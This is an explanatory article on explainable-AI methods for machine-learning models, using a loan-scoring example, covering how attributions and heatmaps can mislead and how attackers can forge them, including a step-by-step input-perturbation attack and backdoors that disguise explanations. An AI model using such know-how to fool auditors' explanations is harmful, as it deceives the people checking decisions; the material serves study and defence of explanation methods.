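# How explanations of AI models fail or are manipulated, and how far to trust them

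## What explanation methods compute and where they can be attacked

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research on how to find out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Deep neural networks contain so many learned parameters that even their developers cannot work out the reasons for a decision by reading them. An explanation method takes a model and an input and returns an account of what drove the output, such as a score for each input feature or a heatmap over an image. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model that has already been trained, rather than relying on a model simple enough to read directly. Developers use them to find faults, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis on attacks against explanations, counts the EU's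 General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act among the rules that call for explanations of automated decisions. It also cites a well-known case in which explanations revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

Explanations can also be wrong, and people can forge them. Both problems are easier to follow once it is clear what the methods calculate.

### One loan, several explanations

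Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model f that looks at two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars:

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

The bank lends at a score of 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 0.3, so the bank refuses. The average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and a score of 0.6. The model is simple enough for the reader to check every number below by hand. The expression g(f, x) stands for the explanation that method g returns for model f and input x, a notation from Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

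**The input gradient**, g(f, x) = ∇f(x), is the simplest method. It measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Here it is 0.01 for income and −0.02 for debt, so a thousand dollars of debt moves the score twice as far as a thousand dollars of income. Because the gradient measures only sensitivity, it can miss a feature that mattered a great deal. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1.

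**Integrated Gradients**, the remedy in the same paper, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline r to the input x:

g(f, x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. With the average applicant as baseline, income receives −0.2 and debt −0.1, which together account for the gap of 0.3 between this applicant and the average. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, income receives +0.4 and debt −0.3. Changing only the baseline has turned income from the main reason for the refusal into a point in the applicant's favour. Sundararajan and colleagues take a black picture as the natural neutral baseline for image models, but a loan file has no obvious equivalent.

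**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the score the model would be expected to give if only the features in the set S were known. With d features in all, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, it is the average change in the score when feature i joins the others, over all orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that once one has fixed how to represent a missing feature, this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution as large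 or larger. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. That gives −0.2 and −0.1 again.

Shapley values do not always agree with Integrated Gradients. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of two ratings, 1 for income and 3 for collateral, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits income with the entire score, while Shapley values split the credit equally between income and collateral. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

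SHAP also leaves open how to fill in a "missing" feature. One can use values drawn at random from other applicants, or only values that fit the features already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in lending. If the bank's file also held a postcode that f ignores, the random version would give the postcode a score of zero, but the version that respects correlations could give it a sizeable score because a postcode carries information about income.

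**LIME**, proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It perturbs the input x many times, queries the model f on each altered copy, and fits a surrogate s, a simpler model that approximates f near the applicant. The surrogate minimises L(f, s, πₓ) + Ω(s), where L is the squared gap between s and f, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the usual version, s is linear and its coefficients are the explanation. Noppel puts LIME's default at about 2,000 queries per explanation. Many of the altered copies resemble no real applicant, so the surrogate partly reflects how f behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

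**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains neural networks that process images, such as one the bank might run on photographs of houses offered as security. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit still corresponds to a region of the picture. The method multiplies each activation map aₖ in that layer by a weight wₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map, then adds up the products and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The heatmap is coarse and easy to read, and it differs by class, so in a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" highlights the dog.

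**Counterfactual explanations** present a nearby input that would have received a different decision, instead of giving scores. An income of 60 with the same debt, or a debt of 5 with the same income, would bring the refused applicant's score to exactly 0.5. Both answers are correct, and which one is nearer depends on how the method compares a dollar of income with a dollar of debt.

**Partial dependence plots** describe the model as a whole. The method sets every past applicant's income to 20 and averages the scores, repeats this at 30, 40 and so on, then plots the averages against income. For this bank, the result is a straight line with slope 0.01.

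**Concept-based explanations** relate a prediction to an idea that people have a word for. Baniecki and Biecek give the example of how strongly the prediction "zebra" depends on stripes. The bank might ask how strongly a prediction depends on damaged roofs in its photographs.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution relies on assumptions. They trace these assumptions to choices about what a missing feature means, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow, which perturbations count as local, and which quantity the method conserves as it passes credit back through a network. Users seldom see these choices, but an attacker who knows them can exploit them, which is why Noppel treats the shortcut inside each method as a means of manipulation.

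### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local faithfulness, near the input being explained, since an explanation faithful everywhere would often have to describe the whole model. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. If the bank's model actually refused people by postcode and the letter to the applicant cited debt, the letter would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Those are absurd reasons for classifying a text as atheist, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the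 training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The absurdity was useful because it revealed that the classifier was relying on a quirk of the data.

An explanation method is stable if similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. One strict version in Noppel's thesis, Lipschitz continuity, requires that the distance between two explanations never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. A stable method isn't necessarily faithful. For example, a method that answered "debt" for every applicant would be perfectly stable and useless. Faithful methods can also be unstable, as when a model's score is the smaller of two ratings. For ratings of 1 and 1.01, the gradient puts all the weight on the first rating, and for 1.01 and 1, it puts all the weight on the second. Both gradients are correct, and the output is 1 both times.

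Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This depends on the loan officer's behaviour, so no calculation on f and g can establish it. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends is not relying on it appropriately, even after reading a perfectly faithful explanation. A colleague who has learned from years of defaults where the model goes wrong may rely on it appropriately without any explanation. Plausibility becomes a risk when there is an attacker. Noppel warns that operators may accept good-looking explanations without scrutiny, so a forgeable explanation could leave a system worse off than no explanation.

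### Where an attacker can intervene

The attacker might be an applicant, an intruder, the firm that sold the model or the bank itself, and any of them may have interests that conflict with those of the person reading the explanation. Noppel classifies attacks by the part of the system they target.

The attacker can change the *input*, replacing x with x′. Usually x′ has to stay close to x so that nobody notices, though some attackers are limited to altering a small patch, or need one alteration that works on every input.

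An attacker can change the *training data* so that the victim unknowingly trains a corrupted model f′. Noppel says this kind of attack is largely unexplored for explanations, and the work so far suggests that it is hard. An attack in a master's thesis he supervised manipulated explanations in some settings, but it required tampering with every training batch and failed on a different model of graphics card.

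The attacker can change the model itself from f to f′ by altering its weights or architecture. A bank would notice if its new model performed badly, so f′ has to be about as accurate as f or, more strictly, agree with f on nearly every input.

An attacker may control *the whole system*, meaning everything between the input and what the recipient sees, including g. They can overwrite the explanation or report one computed on another, more presentable model. Noppel still does not rank this attacker above someone who poisons data, because controlling the finished system gives no access to another party's training set.

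An attack can combine these routes. For example, a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger pattern, requires changing the model and later the input. Attackers can also target the reference data, which the list of four does not name separately. SHAP and partial dependence plots average over this data, so whoever picks the rows can change the explanation without changing the model or the applicant's file. Baniecki and Biecek list this attack separately in their catalogue, as X → X′ with g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′).

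An attacker's goal is separate from where they intervene. They can try to change only the prediction, only the explanation, or both. The table shows these three types of attack for a changed input; for a changed model, f′ replaces f.

| Attack type | Prediction | Explanation | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | f(x′) ≈ f(x) | g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x) | The bank still refuses, but the stated reason moves from postcode to debt |
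| Explanation-preserving | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | g(f, x′) ≈ g(f, x) | The bank approves a doctored file, and the explanation looks like that of the honest one |
| Dual | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | g(f, x′) ≈ t, an explanation the attacker chose | The bank approves a doctored file, and the explanation points to a steady job |

In practice, the attacker minimises a sum of two terms, one for the prediction and one for the distance between the explanation they get and the explanation they want. In an explanation-preserving attack, the target is the explanation an honestly trained model would have given. Noppel argues that imitating the reasons an expert would give can backfire, since honestly trained models do not always produce those reasons. He adds a fourth type, the explanation-only attack, in which the attacker ignores what happens to the prediction. He also distinguishes between attackers who want one fixed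 explanation, those who want any explanation far from the original, and those whose target depends on the input, such as an inverted version of the original heatmap.

### What the published catalogues cover

Baniecki and Biecek surveyed more than 50 papers and grouped the common attacks into ten types, each written in the notation above. One changes the input to a trained model. Two change data, either the training set or the rows used to compute the explanation. Three are backdoors called fooling, red-herring and full disguise, which correspond respectively to the prediction-preserving, dual and explanation-preserving types. One fine-tunes the model. Two replace the model with a substitute that looks acceptable when inspected, the first to manipulate a local explanation and the second to manipulate a fairness metric. The last replaces the explanation itself, g → g′, without changing the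 data or the model.

Noppel and Wressnegger published their systematization in 2024, and Noppel's thesis of April 2026 updates its tables of attacks. The systematization classifies attacks by what the attacker can do and what they want, and adds formal definitions of robustness. It deliberately leaves out how people perceive the forged explanations. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed over 70 publications up to March 2024 and arranged them by explanation method and data type, so that a developer can look up which attacks apply to a given system. Unlike Noppel and Wressnegger, they include attacks that use explanations to find the pixels or features most worth altering or to extract private information. They consider using explanations to flip predictions a more practical threat than forging explanations, because it requires less of the attacker.

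Research on attacks covers explanation methods and data types unevenly. All 23 entries in Noppel's table of input attacks target methods that use the model's internals, such as gradients and Grad-CAM, and only four also target methods like LIME. Baniecki and Biecek found that 8 of 11 image studies used the ImageNet photo collection. Their survey and the one by Pachl and colleagues each list only one attack on concept-based explanations and one on counterfactuals. Pachl and colleagues also consider decision trees and other directly readable models neglected. The two surveys identify further gaps in work on text, graphs, time series (including audio), systems that mix several kinds of data, and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The newer entries in Noppel's tables do little to fill these gaps, apart from a 2025 attack on models built to explain themselves.

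When these catalogues list few attacks on an explanation method, that means few people have tried, and the method may still be vulnerable. This matters for the bank because researchers have attacked feature attributions on credit data many times but have hardly tested counterfactuals, which tell a refused applicant what to change.

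## How explanations mislead when nobody is attacking

An explanation can mislead even if the bank, the firm that built its model and the applicant are all honest. Some methods depend too little on the model they are supposed to explain. Others calculate what they were designed to, but people misinterpret the numbers.

### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

Saliency maps are heatmaps that mark which pixels mattered to an image classifier. If a map reflects what the network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised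 more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between pixel and baseline, so the outline of the photograph appears whatever the gradient is. An analyst who looks only at brightness would see a sensible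 heatmap of a bird even when the network's weights are random.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A heatmap that highlights a bird's edges seems to explain the label "bird" even if it reflects nothing about the model, so plausibility is especially poor evidence that a heatmap is accurate.

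Some researchers later used the randomization test to judge whether an explanation method is good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is insufficient for this. They blurred the image regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this measure, the reverse of their ranking in the randomization test.

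They give two reasons for the conflict. First, the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rewards noise. Two maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that returned noise would get a top score, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Second, the test randomizes layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier built on them can either, and a faithful heatmap has to leave the lake blank before and after randomization. In networks with shortcut connections around their layers, randomizing a layer can even leave the output scores clearly correlated with the old ones.

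The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still run the test, but they take more care over measurement. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps, shows that the result can depend on the measure used. After full randomization, cosine similarity, a standard measure, was 0.963, suggesting that hardly anything had changed, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

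Passing the test is weak evidence, since noise can also pass. A failure is more informative, at least when the heatmap stays the same by several measures after every weight is randomized.

### The same model with a different zero

Suppose the bank's data team starts recording income as the difference from 60, the average. The applicant's income of 40 becomes −20, and the team raises the model's constant from 0.2 to 0.8 to compensate:

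f(x) = 0.8 + 0.01 × (income − 60) − 0.02 × debt

Every applicant gets the same score under the new coding as under the old, and this one still gets 0.3. But income's attribution changes from +0.4 to −0.2 under gradient × input, a common method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that the same thing happens in neural networks. They added a constant vector m to every input and changed the bias of each first-layer unit from b to b − wᵀm, where w holds the unit's weights. The unit then computes wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b, so the modified network gives the same output as the original for every image. In their experiment, one network took handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same digits coded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate.

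Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, as did Integrated Gradients with a black image as baseline, because that baseline shifted with the data. The heatmaps differed for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through the network. When the researchers added a checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps with either baseline. They also chose shifts to make a drawing of a cat appear.

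In principle, the analyst can avoid the damage by shifting the baseline by the same m, which leaves the difference x − r and the heatmap unchanged. The heatmap becomes misleading when the baseline keeps its numerical value but the meaning of that value changes, and an auditor who receives scores without the preprocessing code cannot notice this. Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data, but add that this does not protect against every transformation. Guided Backpropagation passes their test but fails the randomization test, so passing either one is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

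### Two models with one score and opposite advice

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Suppose the applicant has x = 2 on the only feature used by two models, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 4 − x. The reference data contain the values 0 and 4 equally often.

Both models predict 2. Over the reference data, f₁ gives 0 and 4, while f₂ gives 4 and 0, so both average 2. With only one feature, the SHAP attribution is the prediction minus that average, which is 0 for both models. Yet the applicant has to increase the feature to raise the score under f₁ and decrease it under f₂, so the attribution doesn't show which change would help. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature, since it is the only feature either model uses.

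Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem for methods with two properties. The first is completeness, here with the average prediction over the reference data in place of the prediction at a single baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second property is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), the method gives feature j the same score as it would for fⱼ alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

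The applicant in the example is exactly at the average of the reference data, which is the only point where linear models cause this problem. The SHAP score in a linear model is w(x − mean), so it is zero at the mean whatever the weight w. At x = 3, the scores are 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, and a user who knows that the model is linear can divide the score by x − mean to recover w.

This solution fails if the model can be nonlinear. Suppose f(x) = x still holds between 2.5 and 4, so an applicant at 3 should still increase the feature, but below 2.5 the function follows a straight line to a value of 2 at x = 0. The average over the reference data is now (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and the attribution at x = 3 falls from 1 to 0. If the line instead goes to 4 at x = 0, the attribution is −1. Changing the value at 0 can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

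Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for any number of features, under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and some of the reference data, even a single training example, must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

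They then treat the user as a statistician testing a hypothesis. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output rises with the feature near x, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution φ and rejects the null with probability h(φ). Specificity is the user's lowest chance, over all the rising models, of correctly keeping the null. Sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all the falling models, of correctly rejecting it. The main theorem is that for any complete and linear method and any rule h,

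specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution φ. The user rejects the null with probability h(φ) for both, so specificity is at most 1 − h(φ) and sensitivity is at most h(φ). Their sum is therefore at most 1. A coin flip that ignores the model also reaches a sum of 1, so the user is guaranteed nothing better than guessing.

The argument also applies to testing whether a model's output responds at all to a spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem rules out that inference unless one knows more about the model. Plain gradients, which use no reference data, correctly show whether the output responds to small enough changes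 in a feature.

A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the ones people train, so the researchers ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance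 on images.

The poor result on whether to raise or lower a feature is probably partly due to the experiment's assumption that a high score means the feature should be raised. Bilodeau and colleagues find the same interpretation in published applications. The formula w(x − mean) shows that it fails even for linear models whenever the applicant is below average on the feature. The bank's applicant has a score of −0.2 for income because 40 is below the mean of 60, but lowering the income further would only hurt. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, which weakly supports this explanation because nobody can be below the minimum. The experiments are therefore good evidence against this common interpretation, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

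### Methods that contradict each other

For the bank's original model, the gradient ranks debt above income, while Integrated Gradients, with the average applicant as the baseline, ranks income above debt. Both are calculated correctly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) named such conflicts and measured how common they are.

Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

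The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, they explained a neural network that used seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more strongly on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling, both scored whole segments of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

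On the tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution relative to a baseline, so Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct. This difference explains much of the disagreement, but it gives little help to a loan officer who has to choose one reason to put in a letter.

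To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people from universities and industry. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. For a third of their choices, they cited the method's theory or publication date. For almost as many, they said the explanation matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing it for its plausibility. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts by arbitrary rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve them. That figure is based on 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

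Measuring faithfulness would be better, but there is no agreed way to do it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. One approach is to build models by hand so that the correct explanation is known in advance. In *XAI-Units* (2025), every attribution method did well on simple weighted sums, but they struggled where the gradient changes abruptly, and LIME and KernelSHAP tended to do worse on strongly non-linear models. When two features cancelled each other out in a hand-built network, gradient-based methods gave both a score of zero.

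Explanation methods still conflict. In case studies on weather data and German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed on whether the same range of feature values raised or lowered the model's output. *GRANITE* (Fumagalli et al., 2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features and to how each method handles the data distribution. It divides the data into regions where one or both of these have little effect, and explanations within those regions are much more consistent. A bank could use this to find the kinds of applicant for whom the choice of method hardly matters.

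Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. The study made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The disagreement was mainly between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In one illustration, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant high-risk, but prior convictions come first in one explanation and age in the other. The models matched on the predicted class, so their underlying scores could differ, and each explanation may be faithful to its own model. Even so, the reason given for the defendant's rating depends on which model the developer picked. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes a related point about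 medical imaging, where heatmaps have reproduced poorly across network architectures.

Agreement between explanation methods is somewhat reassuring, and *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign of robustness. But it doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. Developers can also use the technique in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to control during training how much the methods disagree. When methods conflict, a dishonest bank can report the explanation it prefers.

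### A deciding feature with a score of zero

SHAP has the best-known claim to settle such conflicts, because its scores are the only ones with the three properties that Lundberg and Lee listed. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that the scores can be badly misleading even when computed exactly. They judge the scores against a definition of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

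Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In this example, SHAP gives all the credit to an irrelevant feature. The case to explain is A = 1, B = 1. The output is 1 whenever A is 1, so A is relevant and B is not. The average output is 0.75. The expected output is 1 if we know only that A = 1, and 1.25 if we know only that B = 1. A contributes +0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added after B, so its SHAP score, the average of the two, is 0. B contributes +0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after A, so its score is 0.25.

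Huang and Marques-Silva showed that every kind of mismatch can occur, including irrelevant features outranking relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

A natural objection is that relevance and attribution measure different things, so a mismatch refutes neither. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that a measure of importance cannot reasonably give zero to a feature of paramount importance and the top score to one that serves no purpose in explaining or changing the prediction. The objection is stronger than the paper allows, because B does move this model's output by 2 when A = 0. SHAP averages over those cases, and its scores correctly divide the gap of 0.25 between this output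 and the average. But the paper is right about how people use the scores. A user who reads "importance: 0" will conclude that changing A makes no difference, when changing A is the only way to change this output. The proofs show that such models exist, but not how often trained models behave this way.

The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula, so the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Létoffé and colleagues change only v(S), the value of knowing a set of features, basing it on the logical definition. For instance, if v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, A receives 1 and B receives 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on databases, also discusses the criticism and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

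### What attributions can still do

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results, because specificity and sensitivity are minimums over a very large class of models, including ones that nobody would get by training on loan records. Someone who knows that the bank's model is close to linear can rule out most of the counterexamples and calculate the weight of income by dividing its score, −0.2, by −20, which gives 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that simple learned models also explain why gradients did well on some of their tables. But they prove that even within a family of simple polynomial curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution can contradict the slope for more than a quarter of the models. A user who has only the scores also cannot tell how close to linear the model is.

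Attributions can also help people decide what to investigate, as LIME's did for the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A method used this way only has to be right often enough to make its results worth checking.

A well-defined question can be answered more directly by running the model again. In the one-feature example, f₁ gives 2.1 at x = 2.1 and f₂ gives 1.9, so the applicant can learn which way to move from one extra query. The bank can enter an income of 41 instead of 40 and see the score rise from 0.3 to 0.31.

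Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. To find out whether a model uses a feature, sample n values of it at random from a range of width δ and see whether any of them moves the output. If the model ignores the feature over that range, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

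where L is the steepest slope the model can have. Without a limit on the slope, the change could occur in a spike too narrow for the samples to hit. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A bank or an auditor with access to the model can do that many, but a rejected applicant who has only a letter cannot run the model at all.

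## Changing the input to change the explanation

An attacker who can alter only the input, by amounts too small to notice, can often change the explanation drastically. Researchers had known since 2013 that such alterations, called adversarial perturbations, can make a neural network misclassify an image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) instead changed the heatmap while keeping the classification the same. They worry, for example, about a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has tampered with the scan, the diagnosis "malignant" can be correct while the heatmap highlights healthy tissue, leading the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

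### The attack step by step

For an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and class(x + δ) = class(x)

D measures how far apart two explanations are. The limit ε keeps the change to the input invisible, and the other constraint keeps the predicted class the same. Ghorbani and colleagues scale each heatmap so that its scores add up to 1, so the attack has to change the relative importance of pixels. They tried three versions of D. The first increases when the k pixels that originally ranked highest lose importance, the second when the heatmap's centre of mass moves, and the third when importance becomes concentrated in a region the attacker picks.

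The search starts from the original image. At each step, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase D, moves the value by 0.5 in that direction, and brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among all those produced that the network still classifies as before.

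Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). The gradient of such a network is constant between kinks, so the gradient of the gradient, which the search needs, is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore searches on a copy of the network with smooth units and then tries the result on the real one. Making the copy requires the network's weights.

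Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, with ε set to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the heatmap highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

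When the researchers instead added random noise, raising or lowering every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The attacks displaced far more of them, but a list of top pixels is evidently very unstable even without an attacker. Noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact, however, so the shifts in the centre of mass are better evidence of what an attacker adds.

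The same weakness affects explanations based on training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions estimate which training images contributed most to a prediction. After a single-step attack on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct label of "sunflower", while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

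### Why the gradient swings while the output hardly moves

The bank's loan model from the earlier sections is immune to an attack on its gradient, because the gradient is 0.01 for income and −0.02 for debt whoever applies. The attack needs a model that bends. A small example is

f(x, y) = x + 0.01 sin(100y)

The gradient for x is always 1, and the gradient for y is cos(100y). At y = 0 both are 1, so the explanation rates the two features equally important. Moving y to about 0.0157 raises the output by only 0.01, but the gradient for y falls to 0, so y appears irrelevant. At about 0.0314, the output returns to its original value and the gradient for y is −1.

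For any smooth model, the change in the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the second derivative for y reaches 100 in size, so a tiny step can change the gradient a lot. Ghorbani and colleagues add that high dimension makes matters worse. For a model q(wᵀx), one weighted sum followed by a curve q, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes each gradient score by a relative amount of

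ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) × q″/q′

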